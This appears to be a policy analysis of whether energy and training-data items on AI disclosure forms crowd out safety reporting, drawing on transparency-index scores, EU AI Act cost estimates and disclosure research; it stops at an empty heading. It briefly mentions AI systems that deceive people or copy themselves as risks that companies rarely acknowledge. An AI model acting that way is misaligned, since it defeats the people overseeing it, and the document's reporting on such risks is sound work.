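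Some answers in the transparency index could be reused across items. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 items, that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information for 33 items, and Google did so for 30. Google sometimes added reasons specific to the item, such as the risk that details about training data would help someone poison the data. These open refusals are more honest than vague assurances and much easier to count.

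Answers in standard wording can also be informative. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied their format for almost every item. On risk evaluation, IBM gave numerical scores for seven kinds of harm, including deception, violence and leaks of personal information. The sample showed IBM what the researchers wanted, but IBM still had to run the tests to get those scores.

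### What complying with the AI Act might cost

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act mostly concern other kinds of AI. The European Commission based its early figures on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which led to a widely quoted estimate that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of AI regulation, used the Commission's assessment to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025.

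CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that led the original study, objected that people were applying the 17% figure too widely. The figure covered only high-risk systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure, which the study assumed would be about 10% of all AI systems. Even for those systems, the full 17% applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements in their ordinary business.

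Much of the dispute was about quality management systems, meaning a company's written procedures for making sure its products meet the rules. The Center for Data Innovation's estimate included the hundreds of thousands of euros it costs to set one up. Commission staff said this was misleading because most companies making AI systems already had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Both sides could be right about different companies, since a medical device maker probably has these procedures and a new software company may not.

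The Future Society, a nonprofit that favours stricter AI rules, estimated in December 2023 that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a general-purpose model, depending on the model's size. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used the European Parliament's draft, which was stricter than the other proposals then under negotiation.

| Estimated cost for each model | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
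|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society estimated that internal evaluations of the smaller model would take five people three months, in addition to companies' existing testing teams. Three would be operations and legal staff, and two would be researchers who try to make the model misbehave. The Future Society deliberately assumed high costs, including San Francisco salaries and a second external evaluation after the model failed the first. It called its method a back-of-the-envelope calculation and used a draft of the Act that differs from the final version.

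In these estimates, documentation costs the same for every model, but evaluation costs rise with model size. Documentation and quality management make up about 44% of the compliance cost for the smaller model and 25% for the larger one. If these estimates are roughly right, paperwork is more likely to displace safety work at developers of smaller models.

Compliance's share of total investment is also a misleading guide to crowding out, because developers spend most of that money on hardware. The Future Society estimated that building the larger model would cost nearly €2 billion, of which only about €41 million would pay staff. Compliance would cost 0.07% of the total but more than 3% of the staff budget. Skilled evaluators are a small part of the staff, so the burden on them could be proportionally much higher. A company that can easily afford another million euros may still be unable to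 hire two more people who can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

The estimate also can't show how developers would divide their effort among energy, data and safety, which is the most important comparison for a combined form. The Parliament's draft required ways to measure and log models' energy use and a public summary of copyrighted training data, but The Future Society did not give a separate cost for either.

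### What American rules might cost

There appears to be no official estimate of developers' costs under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The closest federal figure comes from a Commerce Department proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have required the largest AI developers to report quarterly on their training activities, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of adversarial tests, including tests for biological weapons and for models that copy themselves. Companies with large computing clusters would also have reported the clusters' location and total computing power. The proposal was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

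The department estimated a burden of 5,000 hours a year across all companies. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15, which it described as "well-resourced technology companies", according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. That works out at about 333 hours for each company, or two months' work for one person. Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said this was far too low, as reported by Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

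The five people in The Future Society's estimate would work about 2,600 hours in three months, nearly eight times the department's figure. The department estimated how long companies would take to report tests they had already run, whereas The Future Society mainly estimated how long extra tests would take. The gap suggests that reporting a safety test may take much less time than running it. If so, an energy item that only delays the report would do less harm than one that takes people away from the test.

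Official estimates of paperwork burden are not very reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 such estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. One understated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's personal judgement and rarely checked the result afterwards. Rinehart asked three chatbots to estimate the federal reporting burden instead, but their first-year answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, which is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

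California has published estimates of the hours needed to comply with its privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. The rules apply to businesses that handle personal information, most of which do not develop AI models, but the estimates show how officials expect the work to change over time. A risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year and 18 to 36 hours in each later year. If AI disclosures follow the same pattern, any crowding out would be worst when a form is new. The time needed for safety items might fall more slowly, because each new model needs new tests, whereas a developer can reuse its method for calculating energy use.

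### Small developers

A fixed cost is a heavier burden on a small company. In The Future Society's estimate, the same €360,000 for documentation and quality management is 0.02% of the investment in the larger model and 0.59% of the investment in the smaller one. Axel Voss (2022), a German Member of the European Parliament, calculated that a quality management system would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized business by 40%, or about €400,000, assuming sales of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. His calculation concerned high-risk systems, and a company that already had such procedures would pay less.

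Small companies also pay more per hour if they have to hire outsiders. California assumed an average of $56.40 an hour for a risk assessment, or $6,768 for the first year. Rinehart found that cybersecurity consultants charged about $148 an hour, which would raise the first-year cost to $17,760. Hiring a consultant might reduce crowding out, though, because the company's own engineers could continue their work. A company that can't afford a consultant will probably give the form to an engineer.

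Small developers are therefore the most likely to have a positive c, but many of the new safety laws do not cover them. Bloomberg Government reports that SB 53 regulates models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small developer in California may have to describe its training data under AB 2013 without having to publish anything about severe risk. If the data summary takes time away from safety, the developer will cut voluntary testing, and the cut will not appear in a safety disclosure because the law does not require the developer to make one.

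Under H.R. 8094, crowding out could be clearest at a small company. A start-up with a few dozen staff could pass the bill's threshold of 10 million monthly users and would then have to answer items on data, risk and computing power together. The bill's help for small businesses would reduce this problem but might not remove it. In the EU, a start-up with enough money for computing power could also train a model with systemic risk while having very few compliance staff.

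### What happened when researchers asked for a hundred answers

The 2025 transparency index provides some evidence of how much effort companies will make. It works much like a voluntary combined form, except that each of its 100 items is worth one point regardless of how much work it takes. A company that wanted the most points for the least effort would start with the easy items.

In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted prepared reports. In 2025, only 7 of 23 did, and all 7 had taken part the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

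Workload may have contributed to the fall in participation, because 55 of the 100 items were new and only 9 were unchanged, so companies could reuse few of their answers from 2024. But the researchers had also made some items stricter, and companies had become more worried about copyright lawsuits and competitors. Companies that don't want to answer can also use a busy team as an excuse. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that the form was too much work.

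After the first round of scoring, the researchers sent all 13 companies their initial scores and gave them a week to respond. Many then exchanged emails or held meetings with the scorers. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 items, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the average final score. The largest increase was 19 points, for the Israeli developer AI21 Labs.

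Some of the increase in transparency scores came from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently. The rest suggests that a company's score depends on how much staff time it spends on the index, as well as on how willing it is to disclose. A regulator that scored a first draft might mistake a lack of time for secrecy. But the averages cover all subjects, so they don't show whether companies spent the extra time on safety, data or energy.

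The index also lets companies answer some items with little effort. A developer that rents its computers can receive the energy point by stating that it does not have the figure and naming the supplier that does. Staff then don't have to spend weeks obtaining the figure, but readers still don't learn how much energy the model used.

AI could reduce the effort all of this work takes. Wan and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to search for public information about the six companies that had not prepared reports. It found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 items per company, and missed information they had found on 4 to 16. The researchers still had to check its findings because some were irrelevant. Models in late 2026 are far more capable, so a small developer could now have one draft most of a form from its internal records. This would bring c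 closer to zero for the writing, though an engineer would still have to check the draft. Boilerplate would also take almost no effort to produce, even if it appeared specific to the model.

No published study appears to measure how one team's hours shift between energy, training-data and safety items. The nearest tests of the multitask model come from other industries, such as nursing homes. A direct test would need time records from the same staff before and after a new energy item took effect, ideally at both small and large developers. The records would also have to separate time spent on evaluations from time spent writing about them. Companies that bill by the hour keep records like these, but AI developers may not, and they would have little reason to publish them.

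## What developers have disclosed so far

What developers publish is the best evidence on whether easy items crowd out hard ones, because there are no records of staff time. The energy used in training is one of the things developers disclose least, although it takes only one number. They publish somewhat more about risk, but usually without the details an outsider would need to repeat their tests. If easy items were crowding out hard ones, their documents should instead contain plenty of energy figures and little about safety.

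### Scores in the Transparency Index

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored one leading model from each of 13 companies, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 89.4% of the scores before discussing the rest. Totals averaged 40.69 out of 100 and ranged from 14, for both xAI and the image-model developer Midjourney, to 95 for IBM.

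On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 points for the resources that go into a model, 13.8 of the 30 for the model itself, and 17.8 of the 36 for its distribution and use. Energy and training data count as resources, and risk counts under the model. But these groups are broad, and the model group includes some very easy items, such as the terms of use, which every company published.

Narrower topics give a fairer comparison. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both earned every point for computing power and energy, which greatly raises the average for that topic. The last column of the table excludes both companies and is calculated from the published scores.

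| Topic | Items | Average of all 13 companies | Average without IBM and Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and energy | 9 | 26% | 12% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 12 | 31% | 22% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 5 | 15% | 5% |
| Risks | 5 | 32% | 25% |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 37% | 33% |

Companies scored better on both safety topics than on energy or data, whether or not IBM and Writer are included. Some items are harder to satisfy than others, so small gaps between topics mean little. For example, a company can earn one of the risk points by listing the risks it considered, which is much less work than testing for them.

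### Energy figures

Even the 12% figure overstates energy disclosure, because one of the topic's nine items is just the name of the computing provider, which a company that owns its data centres can give in a few words. Nine of the 13 companies disclosed it. Without that item, the 11 companies other than IBM and Writer earned 5 of a possible 88 points, or 6%.

Only IBM and Writer earned the point for the energy used in the final training run. The other 11 did not, though they could have earned it by naming a supplier that held the figure. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact. Meta was the only large American technology company to disclose any. It estimated that training its model had caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions, or zero tons after counting the clean energy it had bought to match its electricity use.

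Developers seem able to fill some of these gaps. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that training its model had used between 570 and 760 megawatt-hours, but it gave no energy figure in 2025. A company that has calculated this figure once can probably do so again, unless it has changed to a supplier that won't provide the records.

Dalerci and colleagues found a similar gap in MÖVE, their benchmark for the German public sector. They based 20 of its 21 transparency questions on the EU's Model Documentation Form, and the other was whether the provider had signed the Code of Practice. The 39 models averaged 26.9 of 42 points. Providers scored 97.0% on describing a model's architecture and 93.6% on identifying the model and its version, but only 11.5% on computing power and energy. Providers published nothing about the energy used in training for 33 of the models.

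Providers can score this low without breaking the law, because the EU requires them to document energy use for the authorities, not to publish it. Many of the models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, also came out before the EU's documentation duties began to apply in August 2025. The 39 models come from only 13 providers, so one company's practices can count several times in the score.

MÖVE also has no question about the results of risk evaluations, because the Form doesn't have one. So MÖVE can show that energy disclosure is poor, but not whether safety disclosure is better or worse.

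### Training data

Some companies disclose even less about their data than about energy. In the Transparency Index, eight of the 13 companies earned no points for disclosing the size and make-up of their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals between AI developers and publishers. OpenAI earned one of the 12 points for disclosing how it acquired its data.

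Models scored higher on training data in MÖVE, averaging 48.4%. But that average includes a question about the training process, and a partial answer earns half the points. Providers fully documented how they selected and prepared their data for only 7 of the 39 models. For 20 models, they published nothing about how they looked for unsuitable material such as illegal content.

The public training-data summaries that the EU requires should eventually fill some of these gaps. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the EU began requiring them for new models. They found four, plus a similar Microsoft document that was not labelled as the official summary. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

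Each document was checked against up to 242 criteria. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score covers whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% | 71.1% |
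| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document shows that developers can give vague answers to factual questions too. In response to the template's question about training data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues called this neither relevant nor clear. If the same sentence had appeared in a safety field, readers might have blamed its vagueness on the difficulty of measuring safety.

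A developer can score high and still tell readers little. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The evaluators also worked from the published documents, so they could not tell whether a developer had left out a dataset.

Most of the developers that published good summaries are much smaller than Google or OpenAI. If a shortage of staff were the main obstacle, the largest companies should have published first. They may have waited because they had more to lose from lawsuits, or because the Commission could not yet fine them. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required. This comparison is limited because the search could only find developers that had published something, and many small developers may have published nothing for lack of time.

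California's training-data law, AB 2013, does not cover energy or severe risk, so its disclosures show how developers describe their data when a form covers nothing else. Shen and colleagues examined early statements from developers including OpenAI and Google and judged them too vague for people to act on, though they did not study compliance systematically.

### Risk evaluations

More companies list risks than publish test results for them. Nine of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index listed the risks they had considered. Four of them (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM also published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Similarly, eight companies listed their safeguards, three published evidence of how well they worked, and none let outsiders reproduce that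 evidence.

Of the 13 companies, four published risk evaluations and two published energy figures, while 12 published some tests of what their models do well. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue its developer.

Developers can earn the point for reproducible tests more easily with tests of milder risks than with tests of the worst ones, because publishing prompts about violent content, one of the subjects IBM tested, is less dangerous than publishing prompts for a biological-weapons test.

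These scores cover models from the first half of 2025, and the leading developers have published much more since then. But longer reports can still omit information readers need, as METR's reviewers found with Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

Rules and company policies often allow such gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined whether laws, voluntary standards and company policies require or recommend particular details in evaluation reports. They covered details essential to the integrity of an evaluation in only 8 of 21 cases, and evaluators' resources and access in only 2. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise in its Preparedness Framework to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model. But the framework also lets the company redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety.

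Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how well developers comply with California's SB 53. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the law does not directly require outside evaluation, so a developer could understate the risks of models it uses only inside the company. But the paper argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later compare their published frameworks with what happened. Developers must report quarterly on catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, but those reports are confidential.

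### Which risks companies mention

Companies can write at length about AI risk without mentioning the risks that most worry safety researchers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. They used a language model to classify the passages and had people check the results. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company of any kind mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or copy itself.

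This was a very low bar, because a company only had to recognise a risk, not describe a response to it. But the sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it in December 2025. Both companies write about misalignment at length, so including them would have raised the 15% figure.

Companies may mention discrimination more often because it is already illegal in many places and they have long had policies on it. Whatever the reason, familiar risks could take up most of a safety field. A separate question about misalignment would probably help, but removing the energy item from the form would not. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks.

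### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets, includes many developers beyond the 13 companies in the Index. Developers can publish a card describing each model, and some cards have sections on both limitations and environmental impact, which makes them a voluntary combined disclosure. Liang and colleagues' study of 32,111 cards, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that fewer than half of the models had a card. Where a card existed, developers rarely filled in either section.

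Another study they cite gives more support to the crowding-out claim. Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 model cards against the documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information about safety and interpretability (how far people can understand how a model works). This pattern would be expected if developers answered the easy questions and stopped. But the developers were writing voluntary cards, not completing the Act's documentation, so they may never have considered the safety questions.

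Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked for explicit mentions of the AI Act on the site up to September 2026. They found them in 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards, or about 1 in 3,000. In 1,129 of these, the developer stated that the model or dataset complied with the Act or that someone else was responsible for compliance, often in only a sentence or a short paragraph. Nine cards said that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One relied on a computing threshold that appears only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

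The low number of mentions of the law is poor evidence of non-compliance, because a developer can document a model properly without naming the law, and the law may not require documentation for many of the models on the site. The statements themselves are more informative. They rarely explain how the developer complied, and a few words about responsibility are easy to add to any card.

Some developers may respond to documentation duties by withdrawing a model. In one discussion on the site, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired them partly to prepare for the AI Act. Old models are the most likely to have missing records, so a longer form could leave fewer of them available.

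### The Hiroshima reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The first version, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Most concern how a company identifies, manages and communicates risk.

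The questionnaire covers both safety and training data, but it has no field for energy use. One question covers the sources of training data, "as appropriate", and two others cover data quality and copyright. The environment comes up only in questions about research and investment, so a company could describe a project that uses AI to save electricity without disclosing how much electricity its own models use.

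The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed them for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. According to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, an OECD news item reposted by EACCNY, many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and tools that use AI. The participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

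But companies write these reports about themselves and nobody verifies them. Saeri and colleagues report that reviewers found the first answers high-level and difficult to compare or check. This is partly because of how the questions are written. For example, a company can truthfully answer a question about how it addresses risks over the life of an AI system with a list of good practices. No Hiroshima question requires a measurement, unlike the energy item on the EU's Form.

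These reports are among the more useful evidence on whether energy questions crowd out safety answers. Companies gave only general safety answers on a questionnaire that was mostly about safety and required no energy figures, so energy questions cannot have been the cause. On another form, energy questions might still make a weak safety answer weaker, but removing them would not be enough to make it good.

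Version 2.0 of the questionnaire came out in May 2026. According to OECD (2026), it is simpler, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and has different questions for companies that develop models and companies that only use them. More than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which took part in the first round, were not on that list, although they could still submit reports later. Wider participation may benefit the organisations that take part, but it will make the answers even harder to compare.

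### Whether the EU's rules made a difference

Excluding the two points awarded for signing the Code of Practice, models from signatories scored slightly lower overall in MÖVE than models from other companies, with 25.6 points against 26.3. Including those points, they scored 27.6. If the Form had made companies more open about energy, signatories should disclose more than other companies.

Signatories also did worse on the Form's subjects that readers find hardest to learn about. They scored 5.6% on computing power and energy, compared with 16.7% for non-signatories, and 45.1% on training data, compared with 51.2%. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that this is because more of the non-signatories' models have openly available weights, and developers who release weights tend to document more about how they built the model. Signing the Code therefore probably did not make developers disclose less.

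Companies that signed the Code scored an average of 11.2 points higher on the Transparency Index than those that didn't. Most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models. The researchers doubt that the Code affected how much companies disclosed, because it came out halfway through their research.

The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the fall should not be blamed on the EU's rules either. More than half of the items were new in 2025, and the set of companies had changed. In 2024 every company prepared its own report and could use it to reveal new information. In 2025 the researchers had to score six of the 13 companies from public sources, and four of those six (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the Index.

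Some companies became less open, as AI21 Labs did about energy. Meta's total fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and Amazon's by two. But Mistral did not prepare a report in 2025, and readers cannot tell from the totals how much of each fall came from the new questions.

### Why cause and effect remain unclear

The Index does not show companies disclosing less about risk when they disclose more about energy, which might happen if disclosing energy use took effort away from safety. Across the 13 companies, the correlation between the score for computing power and energy and the score for risk is about 0.5, where 1 means the two scores rise together perfectly and −1 means one falls as the other rises. This figure depends heavily on IBM, which earned full marks for both. Without IBM the correlation is only about 0.1, and with so few companies neither figure is reliable.

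A company's general openness could also hide a trade-off between energy and risk disclosure. IBM may disclose more about everything, and might have written even better risk answers if it had not worked on energy. Writer earned every point for computing power and energy but only 40% for risk, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned none for computing power and energy and 60% for risk. These differences could reflect how the companies divided their time, but they could just as easily reflect their customers, their competitors or the dangers of their models.

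A developer that published no energy figure cannot have shortened its public safety report to make room for one. But its staff may still have spent time on energy, because signatories of the Code normally have to keep a training-energy figure on record. An engineer could have spent weeks on that figure without the work appearing in the documents that researchers score.

Researchers would need the completed Forms to see whether this happened, but the Forms are confidential. Even the AI Office may have few complete Forms to compare, because it receives only the items it requests.

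Even with a before-and-after study of public documents, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the energy item, because the EU's duties to document energy use and to assess systemic risk began to apply on the same day. If a company's safety disclosures improved after that date, the new safety duties could have hidden any harm from the energy item. If they got worse, the company might have moved its best material into the confidential Model Report. The AI Office could help by publishing anonymous totals, such as how many providers entered "N/A" for energy and how many Model Reports it sent back for more detail.

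## What readers take from a label that covers several subjects

Readers may learn nothing about safety from a combined form, even if the developer completes every item carefully, because they may stop at the energy rating or see only an overall grade. The risk is greatest for the public, who spend little time on any label. Corporate buyers have more reason to read closely, and regulators read disclosures as part of their job.

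### The argument that disclosure overwhelms people

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the best-known case against mandated disclosure, arguing that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One problem is overload, when a single disclosure contains more than a reader can absorb. The other is accumulation, when people receive so many disclosures that they could study only a few, even if each were short and clear.

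His example is the American mortgage. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, tested new designs for its mortgage disclosure and produced a simpler form that did well in its experiments. But that form is only one of at least 50 that a borrower receives when signing for a loan, easily more than a hundred pages in all. No single agency has the power to shorten the whole set.

Ben-Shahar compares readers' attention to a common pasture that lawmakers overgraze, because each new mandate leaves less attention for the others. If he is right, an energy disclosure competes with a safety disclosure for attention even when the two are in separate documents, and splitting a combined form would not give anyone more time to read.

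Safety disclosure can also compete with safety measures for resources. The Cato Institute's *Too Much Information* retells an example from Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book. After a murder became national news, politicians required universities to publish figures on campus crime. The official instructions run to 200 pages and a typical disclosure to more than 10,000 words. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that this work takes resources from other campus needs, including safety, and has hardly any effect on readers' decisions or on crime.

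Bubb, in *TMI?*, replies that a presumption against all disclosure is as mistaken as too much faith in it, and that researchers should test which disclosures work. *Disclosure as Distribution* adds that a disclosure that partly succeeds should not be counted as a failure. A few sophisticated readers may push sellers to improve a product for everyone, including customers who read nothing. A public safety item on an AI form probably has its best chance of working this way, because most customers will never read it.

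### When disclosure changes decisions

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined 18 disclosure policies and found that the clearly effective ones gave people facts they wanted when and where they could act on them. Customers see a restaurant's hygiene grade in the window as they decide whether to go in, but people choosing a home seldom see figures on pollution from a nearby factory. The researchers rated eight policies on how far users had built the information into their decisions, and only restaurant grades and corporate financial reports clearly scored high.

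The restaurant grade combines a hundred criteria into one letter. Fung and colleagues think it works because people trust the inspectors, can picture a filthy kitchen and have a simple choice to make. The colour-coded terrorism warnings that the US government introduced in 2002 had none of these advantages. People did not know what kind of attack a colour referred to or what to do about it.

An energy rating for AI models would be more like the restaurant grade, because a customer who cares about electricity can pick the model with more stars. A single rating for severe risk would be more like the terrorism warning, since it would have to cover dangers as different as biological weapons and agents that break into other companies' systems, and most people could do little about either. Fung and colleagues conclude that simple scales suit subjects on which experts agree and users have similar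 goals. AI safety meets neither condition, because experts still disagree about how to measure it, and a parent and a weapons inspector want to know different things.

In a later article, *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) argue that policymakers should look for other tools, such as binding standards, when a subject has no agreed metrics. That would count against a public rating for safety. But they also warn that revealing only one quality can skew people's choices when they care about several. If lawmakers left safety off a label because it was hard to grade, the energy stars would have even more influence. Companies may also respond badly to partial disclosure. For example, hospitals that have to report only some aspects of patient safety may let other risks increase.

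### The public and the halo effect

In a halo effect, a good opinion of one quality raises people's opinion of unrelated ones. Someone who sees five stars for energy on a public AI label might assume that the model is also safe.

Büttner, Gassler and Teuber (2024), in *Does the Eco-Score lead to a halo effect?*, tested a label that grades the environmental impact of food from A to E. They showed 1,010 people in Germany pictures of made-up packets of spaghetti, strawberry yoghurt and crisps. Each person saw all three products with an A, a C, an E or no label, and rated them on seven-point scales. An E made people expect the food to taste worse and think it less healthy, which made them less willing to buy it. People who cared strongly about the environment or their health were in some cases more prone to a favourable halo, but these differences were small.

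Earlier studies had mixed results. Büttner and colleagues cite one in which people thought fair-trade chocolate had fewer calories, and another that did not find this effect for chocolate, nuts or juice. In some studies, people rated organic food as less tasty. Organic labels had no effect on ratings of bottled water, where the production method does not influence the taste.

The closest evidence on safety comes from two experiments in which people assumed that products labelled "100% biodegradable" were also safe for consumers. That assumption is understandable for a cleaning product, because harsh chemicals might harm both rivers and skin. People may see less connection between a model's electricity use and its dangers, so the halo could be as weak as it was for bottled water. Readers who assume that a low-energy model is safer might sometimes be right, because such models are often smaller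 and less capable, but a small, efficient model can still encourage a child to harm herself.

These experiments do not show that combining subjects makes the halo worse. Someone who sees only energy stars has nothing else to judge safety by, whereas a clear safety warning beside the stars might correct the impression they give. Researchers could test this by showing some people an energy rating alone and others the same rating with a safety answer.

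*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) studied labels for AI systems that resembled energy labels and the Nutri-Score, which grades how healthy food is. The researchers concluded that the labels were accessible and valuable, but that technical content and unclear metrics limited their usefulness. They recruited participants through social media, which probably attracted people already interested in AI labels. They warned that participants' experience with energy and food labels could have influenced their answers. A safety grade in a familiar design might therefore look as precise as a refrigerator's energy rating.

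*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) examined labels that identify AI-made images, not disclosures about a model. Its focus groups suggested that people's trust in such labels is fragile when some are wrong. If the same is true of model labels, a discredited safety grade could make people doubt the energy and training-data entries next to it.

### Companies that buy AI

Companies can make better use of the same information than individuals can. American employers have to disclose the hazardous chemicals in their workplaces. Fung and colleagues rated manufacturers' use of this information in choosing suppliers as moderate. They rated workers' use of it as low, because it is complicated and many workers have little choice about where they work.

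A company choosing an AI model is in a similar position to those manufacturers. It can assign staff to compare disclosures, question the developer and buy from someone else. It will probably concentrate on items that affect its own costs and legal risks, such as copyright claims over the training data or tests of how often the model gives false answers. A bank that wants a model to draft letters has much less reason to study whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people. The bank might skip that item even if the form covered nothing else, in which case removing the energy item would make no difference.

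Professional readers can also have too much information. In an essay on information overload in securities regulation for The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), Troy Paredes argues that more disclosure is not always better. Corporate financial reports are complex, but Fung and colleagues found them highly useful to investors because brokers, analysts and fund managers interpret them.

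Ben-Shahar doubts that such intermediaries strengthen the case for mandates, arguing that they mostly replace mandated disclosure and do not need it for their work. American mortgage data are a good counterexample. A 1975 federal law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires banks to report their loans by characteristics such as the borrowers' race and income. Few borrowers consult the figures, but community groups, economists and regulators used them to show that racial discrimination was widespread. Advocacy groups then pressed banks to lend more to disadvantaged customers.

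AI intermediaries need mandated disclosure for some items but not others. Outside researchers can test a released model's answers without a form, but they can't measure the electricity used to train it or examine a model that its developer uses only internally. They would benefit most from items on those two subjects.

### Regulators

Officials are the readers least likely to accept an energy rating in place of information about safety. They can request specific information, and the EU's AI Office used its first formal requests to ask about safety. They can also use data that confuses the public. Fung and colleagues report that American regulators use factories' detailed toxic pollution reports to decide where to enforce the law.

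Officials also have limited time. Shen and colleagues warn that enforcing disclosure rules can take staff away from policing more harmful practices. They cite research on restaurant grading, a policy that Fung and colleagues consider a success with customers. An AI regulator could similarly spend months pursuing missing energy figures, leaving its few technical experts no time to question a weak safety argument. Energy disclosure would then crowd out safety review even if every developer had answered the safety item well.

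### What happens when three scores become one

An overall grade spares readers from comparing unlike things, but it also hides how those things were compared. Suppose a regulator scores two models from 0 to 100 on each subject, where higher is better, and averages each model's scores.

| Model | Energy | Training data | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 63 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

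Model A ranks first, although it is much less safe. B would only tie with A even with a perfect safety score, and A would stay ahead even if its own safety score fell to 11. A customer who saw only the averages could not know this.

The order depends on a choice of weights. If safety has weight w and the other two subjects share the rest equally, the grades are

A = 85 − 65w

B = 45 + 45w

B comes first once w is above 40/110, or about 36%. Equal weights give safety 33%, so adding just over three percentage points reverses the ranking. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root, which penalises a very low score more heavily, also puts B first, with about 56 to A's roughly 52.

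An average also affects what developers work on. With equal weights, ten more points for energy raise the grade as much as ten more points for safety. A developer that wants a better grade will choose the cheaper improvement, and buying more efficient chips is often easier than making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests. Separate grades would remove this incentive.

### Why raters disagree

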